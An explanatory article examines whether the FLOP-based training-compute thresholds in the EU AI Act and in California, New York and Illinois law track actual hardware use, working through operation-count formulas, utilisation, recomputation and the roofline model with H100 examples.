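# Do compute thresholds counted in floating-point operations track actual hardware use?

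## What do the legal compute thresholds count, and what is hardware use?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, set in law. When a developer uses more than that to train an AI model, certain legal duties apply to the model or the developer. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators chose these numbers to single out the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Training a model of that size also occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and uses as much electricity as hundreds or thousands of homes use in a year. But the operation count is a reliable measure of hardware use only under certain conditions, because the same number of operations can keep a chip busy for very different lengths of time.

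### The basic quantities

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. A count of FLOP is a total, like kilometres on an odometer. If all eight billion people on Earth did one multiplication per second, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10^26 FLOP. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. People regularly confuse the two terms because they look so alike.

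The operations in a training run adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers adjust the parameters by running text through the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A novel of 100,000 English words is roughly 130,000 tokens. The number of parameters and the number of tokens are enough to estimate the total number of operations fairly well, without looking at the hardware.

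An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Its peak throughput is the highest speed on its datasheet for a given number format. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak throughput of about 10^15 FLOP/s for numbers stored in 16 bits. Real programs run slower, partly because of limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. The H100's bandwidth is about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading its whole 80-gigabyte memory takes about 24 milliseconds. In that time, the arithmetic units can do about 24 trillion operations. A chip-hour is one accelerator occupied for one hour, however much work it does. A server with eight accelerators that runs for ten hours uses 80 chip-hours, even if the chips spend half that time waiting for data.

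### The thresholds in the statutes

The American laws take the figure of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models above that total. It also set a threshold for the speed of computing clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. The state laws kept only the threshold for total operations. EU negotiators settled on a total ten times lower in December 2023.

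| Law | Operations used in training | What the number marks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, European Commission guidelines | more than 10^23 | Indicative line for a general-purpose AI model, if it can also generate language, images or video | Guidelines of July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
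| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | "Frontier model" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | "Frontier model" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 | "Frontier model" | Enacted |

Summaries of New York's law disagree about whether a model must also have cost a certain amount to train, because some describe the text before it was amended. An early bill text from the New York State Senate required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year, and Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, noted that the statute as signed still used compute-cost thresholds. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model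 as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with no condition on cost. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year is classed as "large" and has heavier duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the change as a move to California's definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same operation count and revenue figure. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

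The New York text counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications" by the developer. It does not state how many bits a number must have, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, although a chip can usually multiply the 8-bit numbers in half the time or less. The EU's counting rules are more detailed.

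### A filter for models

The compute thresholds are meant to help identify which models and developers to regulate, not to measure hardware use. Article 51 of the EU AI Act treats the count as rebuttable evidence of "high-impact capabilities". A provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) summarizes the state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under these laws, the count determines who must meet the requirements.

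The New York act covers only foundation models, meaning models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, so a climate simulation of 10^27 operations would fall outside it however many chips it used. The act also exempts universities doing academic research, whatever the size of their clusters. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must publish a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report does not have to give the number of chips, the hours or the electricity used.

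Large AI developers mostly keep their training totals private for competitive reasons. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, included a compute figure for Anthropic's Claude models, along with a loss curve showing how well successive models compress text before any reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This raised the question of how well 10^26 still works as a filter. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted the same passage and relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The clarification matters legally because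 New York's total includes those stages too.

Anthropic had already told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. The new statement extends the point to models that, by Anthropic's account, pushed the frontier of capability in 2026. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the thread, pointed out that "most" is consistent with the company's largest models having used more. One model above the line would make Anthropic a frontier developer under a definition like New York's, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, so it would not cover models below the line.

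Anthropic has concluded that the threshold should be lower. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, called 10^26 the starting point the company accepted when it backed SB 53, and said it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026 because much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms rather than more computing. The totals are self-reported. However, McCandlish also said a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient, which makes the recommendation harder to read as self-serving. His argument casts doubt on the link between operations and capability, but operation counts could still be a good guide to machine time even if a threshold based on them misses capable models.

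### Runtime, chip-hours and energy

"Hardware use" can mean runtime, chip-hours or energy. Runtime is the elapsed time from the start of a run to its end on a given cluster. Chip-hours are the runtime multiplied by the number of accelerators the run occupies. Energy is the electricity the run consumes, in kilowatt-hours, and an energy figure needs to specify whether it covers only the chips or also the rest of the servers and the cooling. These measures do not always change together. Doubling the number of chips will at best halve the runtime and leave chip-hours unchanged. In practice, the chips then spend more time exchanging data, so the runtime falls by less than half and chip-hours rise.

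Two identities connect these quantities to the operation count:

runtime = FLOP / (chips × peak throughput × utilisation)

energy = average power × runtime

Utilisation is the average share of peak throughput that the cluster achieves over the run. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and reaches a utilisation of 40 percent. The cluster then delivers 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, takes 1.25 million seconds, which is about 14.5 days or 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts on average, the cluster draws 24 megawatts and the run uses about 8.3 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as 800 American homes use in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, takes ten times as long and uses ten times as much energy if nothing else changes.

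The runtime formula is true by definition, because utilisation is defined as whatever number makes it correct (as long as the total and the utilisation count the same operations). The formula is informative only if utilisation can be known without first measuring the runtime. If every training run on H100s reached 40 percent utilisation, the operation count would be proportional to chip-hours, at least for that chip and number format. If the run above reached only 20 percent, it would take 29 days and 13.9 million chip-hours, but its statutory total would still be 10^25 operations.

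The energy used per operation can also vary. In the example, it works out to 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. At 20 percent utilisation, this figure would double if the chips drew the same power as before. They would probably draw somewhat less, because a chip uses less electricity while waiting for data than while calculating, so energy use would rise by less than runtime. How well an operation count tracks hardware use therefore depends on how stable utilisation and energy per operation are across runs and chips.

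### Why the link to hardware matters anyway

Even if the laws use the count only as a filter, its relation to machine time matters, partly because a developer often has to apply the filter before the run is over. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a run knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, but it has to estimate utilisation to calculate the total number of operations. If it plans to stay 10 percent below the threshold assuming 40 percent utilisation, and utilisation turns out to be 50 percent, the run will cross the threshold.

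An outsider can run the same arithmetic backwards to check a declared total. Utilisation can never exceed 100 percent, so a cluster cannot have done more operations than chips × peak throughput × time. Twenty thousand H100s working in a 16-bit format need at least 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, so an inspector who knows that a run was shorter can conclude that the total stayed below 10^26 without relying on the developer's claims about efficiency. The inspector does need to know the number format, because the H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, which cuts the minimum to 29 days. The check is much weaker for longer runs, where the answer depends on utilisation. A 100-day run on the same cluster in the 16-bit format would exceed 10^26 only if utilisation were above 58 percent.

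Nesov's reply to the Anthropic figure shows how loose such inferences are when an outsider knows neither the chip count nor the format. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. He then supposed a total four times smaller and changed his guess to a 16-bit format and about 25,000 H100s' worth. His operation count fell by a factor of four and his hardware estimate by only two, as one would expect when the format changes along with the total. Anthropic has published neither number, so both are one commenter's guesses and may well be off.

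The remaining use is estimating energy, which has a legal basis in the EU. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the consumption is unknown, they may base the estimate on the computational resources used. A provider can thus convert an operation count into kilowatt-hours for an official document by assuming a utilisation and an average power. An error in either assumption makes the estimate wrong. If the developer in the example assumed 40 percent utilisation but the cluster reached only 30 percent at the same average power, the documented figure would be 8.3 gigawatt-hours when it should have been 11.

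## How is a training run's operation total worked out?

Training software does not normally count every addition and multiplication, so a developer has to estimate how many operations a run takes. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One starts from the model's design and the amount of training text, and the other from the number of chips and the time they run. Providers may use either, or some other method. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

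### Six operations per parameter per token

The estimate from the model's design, which the Commission calls architecture-based, is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor of 6 comes from the way a neural network does its arithmetic. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of this list is the model's width. Nearly all the parameters are in matrices, and each layer multiplies the list by several of these matrices. If the width is 4,096, a matrix that turns the list into another of the same length has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million. For each parameter, the chip does one multiplication and adds the result to a running sum. These two operations per parameter add up to about 33.6 million for the matrix. Over the whole model, the forward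 pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes 2P operations per token.

The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For each matrix, the chip calculates how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, because the layer below uses this result in its own calculation. It also calculates how the error depends on the matrix's parameters. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4P operations per token. Together, the two passes take 6P operations per token, or 6PD for the whole run. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the EU threshold.

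The same reasoning gives the number of operations when a developer does only part of this work. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes 2P operations per token. If the developer freezes some of the parameters and trains the rest, each frozen one takes four operations per token because the chip can skip calculating how to change it. This figure comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service.

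The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which added up the operations in each step of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper left out small contributions such as biases and normalisation. It also left the embeddings out of P, which are the table that turns each word or word piece in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The Commission's P includes the embeddings. A later study known as Chinchilla also included them, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

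Whether embeddings are counted matters mostly for small models, where leaving them out can bias estimates systematically, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 entries, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has almost a third of its parameters in the embedding table. A model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, has less than half a percent there. Either definition therefore works for a model with 100 billion parameters, like the one in the example above, but the choice can matter near the 10^23 threshold, which the Commission based on models with roughly one billion parameters.

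### Where the formula needs correcting

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the active parameters, those used for a given token. This choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25. The Commission defines P as total parameters, but it offers 6PD only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a provider can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

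The formula instead gives too low a total when a model uses the same parameters several times per token, as "looped" models do by sending each token through the same layers repeatedly. *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* (2026) reports 2,118 billion operations per training step for a model of 135 million parameters that processes 1,024 tokens at a time. 6PD would give about 830 billion. Looping probably explains only part of the gap, because the measured figure includes recomputation, which 6PD leaves out.

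For ordinary language models, the main correction is for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The comparisons themselves involve no parameters, so 6PD misses them, and their number grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues give the cost of a forward pass per token as:

2P + 2 × layers × text length × width

In a standard transformer, P is about 12 × layers × width². The attention term therefore increases the simple estimate by a fraction equal to text length / (12 × width). For a width of 12,288, the increase is 1.4 percent when the texts are 2,048 tokens long and 89 percent when they are 131,000 tokens long.

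The Commission lets providers ignore this term if the model is "large", citing Kaplan and colleagues, but its test for "large" differs from theirs. They required the model's width to be well above one-twelfth of the text length, whereas the Commission compares the number of parameters with that figure. Even a model with one billion parameters meets the Commission's condition for any text much shorter than 12 billion tokens, so the test excludes almost nothing. This looks like a mistake in a footnote. A provider that trains mostly on very long texts could pass the test and still underestimate its total by almost half.

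So far, the correction has been small in practice. Erben and colleagues checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and about 5 percent of the training involved texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more. This gap matches what the attention term would add. At the model's width of 16,384, attention adds about 4 percent for the shorter texts and 67 percent for the longer ones, which averages to about 7 percent if 5 percent of the tokens were in the longer texts.

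A few long texts can account for most of the operations in a typical batch of training data, even when short texts make up most of the tokens, as *NSP* (2026) found for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. A developer that knows only the average length of its texts may therefore underestimate the total. If training shifts mainly to texts of more than 100,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula, such as the one in the appendix to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

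### From chip-hours to operations

The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput of each chip and U the average utilisation. This is the runtime identity from the previous section, rearranged. In one of the annex's examples, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that is about 10^23 operations.

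The developer can get N and L from its own records and H from the datasheet, as long as it picks the peak for the right number format. U, the utilisation, is harder to find. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent, so the same chip-hours could give totals that differ by a factor of three. If a developer assumes 40 percent, the true total will be within 30 percent of its estimate only if the actual utilisation was between 28 and 52 percent.

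Measuring utilisation does not always solve the problem. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the operations the model mathematically needs per second as a share of peak throughput. To calculate it, engineers normally take the number of tokens the cluster processes per second and multiply it by 6P. Over a whole run, that gives:

MFU = 6PD / (N × L × H)

If the developer then uses this value for U, the terms N, L and H cancel out and the "hardware-based" estimate is 6PD again, so the two estimates would match even if 6PD were wrong. In the previous section's example, 20,000 H100s could have done 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 14.5 days at full speed. If the developer calculates from 6PD that the run took 10^25 operations, it will get a utilisation of 40 percent. Multiplying 2.5 × 10^25 by 40 percent then gives 10^25 again.

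This weakens one of the JRC study's main recommendations. Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them, and they define utilisation as MFU. A regulator who knows the chips and the hours from another source can still use the comparison to detect a false declaration, because the declared total might imply an implausible utilisation. But the comparison cannot reveal a mistake in the operation formula. In their sample of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so published figures are not all circular.

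A developer can get an independent value of U from the chip's performance counters, which record the arithmetic it executes. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is unsuitable because it measures the share of time the chip is running any program, and it can be close to 100 percent while the chip is mostly waiting for data. A developer that used 95 percent for U when the true value was 40 percent would more than double its total.

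### What the Commission counts

The total also depends on which operations are included. For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

Cumulative compute includes generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded samples also count. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to include the computing for all 100. Suppose the model generates its own samples, all of equal length, and trains once on each selected sample. At 2P operations per generated token and 6P per training token, generation accounts for 77 percent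 of the total.

Providers can leave out evaluations, safety tests, exploratory research that only teaches staff how to train more efficiently, and failed experiments with synthetic data. Failed experiments may be hard to distinguish from discarded samples in practice, since a developer could run many small batches and call the bad ones experiments. The Commission also excludes the training of larger "parent" models from which a smaller model learns, and of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. All of this work uses chips and electricity, so the legal total can be much smaller than the number of operations a developer ran for a project.

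All operations count equally, whatever their number format. A provider's estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30 percent of the figure it reports, and the provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The JRC study proposes a simpler test for what to include. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. The search counts because its results depended on what the system could do at that moment. Ordinary synthetic data would not count, because other developers could reuse it. In the example with 100 samples, this exclusion would remove the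 77 percent that comes from generation, if another model could use the samples. Erben and colleagues concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, which favours the Commission's reading.

The two documents also differ on other points:

| Question | Commission | JRC study |
|---|---|---|
| Which method? | Any, if accurate to within 30 percent | Both methods, averaged |
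| Synthetic data? | Included unless publicly accessible | Left out if reusable for other models |
| Ten existing models of 10^25 operations each, combined into a mixture-of-experts model? | All ten count, 10^26 in total | Only the largest counts, 10^25 |
| Small contributions? | Covered by the general error margin | No detailed tracking if together below 20 percent |
| Number format? | All operations equal | All equal, with an exception for 1-bit models |

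The exception in the last row is for experimental models that store each parameter in a single bit. Erben and colleagues suggest replacing the factor of 6 with about 0.16 for these models because their operations use about 38 times less energy. The resulting total partly measures energy, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that all operations count equally.

Read literally, New York's definition could include repeated operations that the Commission leaves out, so a developer active in both places may need to calculate two totals. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards that would make the rules harder to game and keep them from discouraging safety work.

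### Recomputation

Of the operations the Commission excludes, recomputation most directly affects the link between operations and chip-hours in an ordinary training run. During the forward pass, the model produces intermediate results, called activations, which it needs again in the backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Nvidia, gives a formula for the memory needed to store them. For a model the size of GPT-3 and a single text of 2,048 tokens, this is about 275 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an A100.

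Developers can spread the activations over many chips, or throw most of them away and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If the chips store only the inputs to each layer, the 275 gigabytes shrink to about 5, but the chips have to repeat the whole forward pass, which takes another 2P operations per token. They then execute 8PD operations, although training the model mathematically requires only 6PD.

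MFU counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts everything the chips execute, including repeated operations. With full recomputation, HFU is a third higher than MFU. A developer using the hardware-based method will therefore get a total that includes recomputation if it takes U from performance counters, but not if it uses MFU.

If a provider correctly reports 6PD, the chips may still have executed 33 percent more operations than reported because of recomputation, which is more than the 30 percent margin. A provider that reports 8PD exceeds the quantity the Commission intends by 25 percent of the reported figure, which is within the margin. The Commission says only that recomputation "need not" be included, so a run with a 6PD of 8 × 10^24 could be recorded as either 8 × 10^24 or 1.07 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold.

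Korthikanti and colleagues measured how much recomputation slows training. For one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, repeating the forward pass made a training step 39 percent longer, compared with an expected 33 percent. The increase was 36 percent for their largest models, with 530 billion and one trillion parameters. They then developed a selective version that recalculates only the parts of attention that take up much memory but need few operations. For GPT-3, this adds 2.7 percent to the operations. Combining it with a better way of dividing the activations among chips reduced the time overhead for the largest models to 2 percent.

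On 2,240 A100s, the model with 530 billion parameters reached an MFU of 42.1 percent with full recomputation and 54.2 percent with the new methods. Adding the repeated operations to the first figure gives an HFU of about 56 percent, against about 55 percent for the second, so the chips were about equally busy in both cases. But the run with full recomputation needs 29 percent more chip-hours to process the same text. Both runs have the same total under the Commission's rules, so the total doesn't reflect this difference in hardware use. A count of executed operations would have reflected most of it.

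Selective recomputation has reduced this problem, at least for texts of moderate length. Korthikanti and colleagues tested it on texts of 2,048 tokens, where repeating attention takes little compute. In training on long texts, recomputing attention takes much more compute than recomputing most other parts of the model, as *NSP* points out, so the gap between executed and counted operations can grow again.

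### The case of Model H

The Commission supports its 10^23 threshold with estimates for eight unnamed models, most with one to four billion parameters. It uses 6PD for six of them. The last, "Model H", is a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 operations, the highest estimate of the eight.

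These details match the model card of Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, which lists 370,000 hours on the same type of chip, so Model H is almost certainly this model. The card also lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to nine trillion tokens, the two inputs 6PD requires. The formula gives about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of the Commission's figure and lower than any of the other seven estimates. The two calculations would agree only if the chips had run at about 5 percent of their peak.

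One possible explanation is that the model learned partly from the outputs of two larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A forward pass through the larger of these takes about 19 times as many operations per token as training the small model. However, Meta lists the time for generating these outputs separately, at 86,000 chip-hours for the whole Llama 3.2 family, so it does not seem to be part of the 370,000. The nine trillion tokens cover only the first stage of training, while the 370,000 chip-hours may include later stages. Attention on long texts also accounts for a larger share of the operations in a small, narrow model. But these additions would have to be very large to close a tenfold gap, so utilisation was probably far below 50 percent, though Meta does not report it on the card.

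Llama 3.2 1B falls below the 10^23 line with 6PD and far above it with the hardware-based estimate. The JRC proposes averaging the two, but this does not give a single figure because its study recommends the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. The geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 and the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23. Both are above the line only because the hardware-based estimate assumes 50 percent utilization. At 5 percent, all the estimates would be below it.

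## How does the roofline model turn an operation count into a runtime?

The Commission assumed a utilisation for Model H, and neither of its counting methods can predict one. The roofline model provides part of that prediction. It uses two figures from a chip's datasheet and two properties of the work to calculate the highest speed at which the chip can do that work, and therefore the shortest possible runtime.

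### Arithmetic time and transfer time

An accelerator keeps a model's parameters and intermediate results in its main memory and has to copy them to its arithmetic units before it can calculate anything. Any piece of work therefore needs two kinds of time:

arithmetic time = operations / peak throughput

transfer time = bytes moved / memory bandwidth

If the chip fetches the next numbers while it is still working on the last ones, the two times overlap, and the longer one determines when the work is finished:

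runtime ≥ max(arithmetic time, transfer time)

Dividing the number of operations by this runtime gives the speed. If the arithmetic takes longer, the operations cancel out and the speed is simply the peak. If the transfer takes longer, the speed is operations / (bytes / bandwidth), which is the same as the bandwidth times the operations per byte. So:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak throughput, memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

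*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) presents the model in this second form. Operational intensity is the number of operations the chip performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. The paper counts only the traffic that gets past the caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. If the chip fetches a 16-bit number once and uses it a thousand times from its cache, that adds two bytes to the traffic, not two thousand. The intensity therefore depends on the program and the chip as well as the mathematics.

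The name comes from the shape of the graph. The horizontal axis is operational intensity and the vertical axis is attainable FLOP/s, both on logarithmic scales. On the left, the limit rises in a straight line, because each doubling of intensity doubles the speed that the memory can support. On the right, the limit is flat at the peak throughput. Work whose intensity puts it under the sloping part is memory-bound, and work under the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point:

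ridge point = peak throughput / memory bandwidth

The ridge point is the lowest intensity at which a chip can reach its peak throughput. A chip with a faster arithmetic unit and the same memory has a higher ridge point, so more of its work is memory-bound. Williams and colleagues compare two AMD processors with the same peak memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak throughput, which raised the ridge point from 1 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 would run no faster on the newer processor.

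To test the model, Williams and colleagues ran four scientific programs on four computers, and all 16 measured speeds stayed within the model's limits. One of the programs multiplies a mostly empty matrix by a vector, at about 0.25 FLOP per byte. An Intel machine with a peak of 75 billion FLOP/s ran it at 2.8 billion. An IBM machine with a peak of 29 billion ran it at 11.8 billion, about four times as fast, because its memory was faster.

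### The H100's ridge point

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists a 16-bit throughput of 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), about twice the peak used in the earlier examples. According to Nvidia's datasheet, this figure applies "with sparsity", and the throughput without sparsity is half as high. Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications if the parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. Ordinary training doesn't use it, so the relevant peak is about 989 TFLOP/s. If a developer used 1,979 TFLOP/s in the Commission's hardware-based method with a normal utilisation figure, it would report twice the true total.

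Dividing the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s by its bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second gives a ridge point of about 295 FLOP per byte. Since a 16-bit number takes two bytes, the chip has to do about 590 operations for every number it moves to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. At an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, the limit is 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of a percent of the peak. The limit rises to 33.5 TFLOP/s at an intensity of 10 and 335 at 100, and stays at 989 from 295 onwards.

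Suppose the H100 multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, a plausible size for a layer of a large language model. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations, or 1.1 trillion in this case. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, each with n² two-byte numbers, so it moves 6n² bytes, or 403 megabytes. The intensity is 2n³ / 6n² = n/3, about 2,730 FLOP per byte, far above the ridge point. The arithmetic takes 1.11 milliseconds and the transfer takes 0.12, so the runtime is at least 1.11 milliseconds.

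Now suppose the chip multiplies one such matrix by a single vector, a list of 8,192 numbers. This takes 2n², or 134 million, operations. The chip must read the whole 134-megabyte matrix and uses each number only once, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. The arithmetic would take 0.14 microseconds, but the transfer takes 40 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. The runtime per operation is about 295 times that of the first example.

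Even two programs that do the same calculation can have very different runtimes. Multiplying two matrices is mathematically the same as multiplying the first matrix by each column of the second. If the H100 did this one column at a time and read the first matrix again for each column, it would perform the same 1.1 trillion operations and get the same result, up to rounding. It would take 328 milliseconds instead of 1.11, but a law that counts operations would treat the two programs the same.

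Some work does not appear in an operation count. Williams and colleagues mention a step in one of their programs that rearranges a table of numbers without doing any arithmetic. Copying the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix into a different order takes the H100 at least 80 microseconds, twice as long as multiplying it by a vector, but adds no FLOP to the count.

### How batch size changes the intensity

Language models process many tokens at once, and each layer multiplies the numbers for all of these tokens by the same matrix. With one token, this is the multiplication by a vector. With 8,192 tokens, it is the multiplication of two full matrices. In between, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every token in the batch. For a batch of B tokens and a square matrix of width n, the intensity in a 16-bit format is:

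B × n / (n + 2B)

When B is much smaller than n, this is approximately B. The table below applies the formula to the H100 and the matrix above. The longer of the two times limits the runtime.

| Tokens in the batch | FLOP per byte | Arithmetic time (microseconds) | Transfer time (microseconds) | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 40.1 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 63 | 8.7 | 40.7 | 21% |
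| 256 | 241 | 34.7 | 42.6 | 82% |
| 1,024 | 819 | 139 | 50.1 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 1,112 | 120 | 100% |

Going from one token to 64 multiplies the operations by 64 but adds less than 2 percent to the runtime, so in this range the operation count is almost useless for estimating how long the chip is busy. Going from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 multiplies both the operations and the runtime by eight. Runtime becomes proportional to the operation count at about 320 tokens.

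*All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, turns this into a rule of thumb. A 16-bit matrix multiplication becomes compute-bound at about 240 tokens on most TPUs, Google's own chips, and at about 300 on the H100. The tokens can come from one long text or many short ones. The textbook's example of a training batch has 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each, spread over 128 GPUs. Each GPU gets about 16,000 tokens, more than 50 times the number needed, so the large matrix multiplications in ordinary training are compute-bound. During generation, however, the model produces only one token per text at a time, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) classifies generation as memory-bound.

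The rule is less reliable for narrow matrices. If the width is 1,024 rather than 8,192, the H100 needs a batch of about 700 tokens to become compute-bound, because the numbers for the tokens make up a larger part of the memory traffic. Below a width of 590, no batch is large enough, since the intensity can never exceed n/2. Small models tend to have narrower matrices, so they need larger batches to avoid being memory-bound.

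Mixture-of-experts models also lose some of their margin because each expert processes only part of the batch. If one chip held all 256 experts and each token used 8 of them, a batch of 16,000 tokens would give each expert only about 500. That is enough to keep the chip compute-bound for a wide matrix, but not for one of width 1,024. *How To Scale Your Model* also works through the extreme case, in which every token needs its own matrix. With 8-bit numbers, the intensity then stays at about 2 operations per byte however large the batch is, so the chip remains memory-bound.

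### Several levels of memory

The calculation for two full matrices assumed that each number crosses between main memory and the chip only once. The H100 can't simply load both matrices at once, because they take up 268 megabytes and its largest cache holds 50, according to Nvidia's H100 architecture paper. Programs instead divide the matrices into tiles that fit into the small memories next to the arithmetic units, and they load many of the tiles repeatedly.

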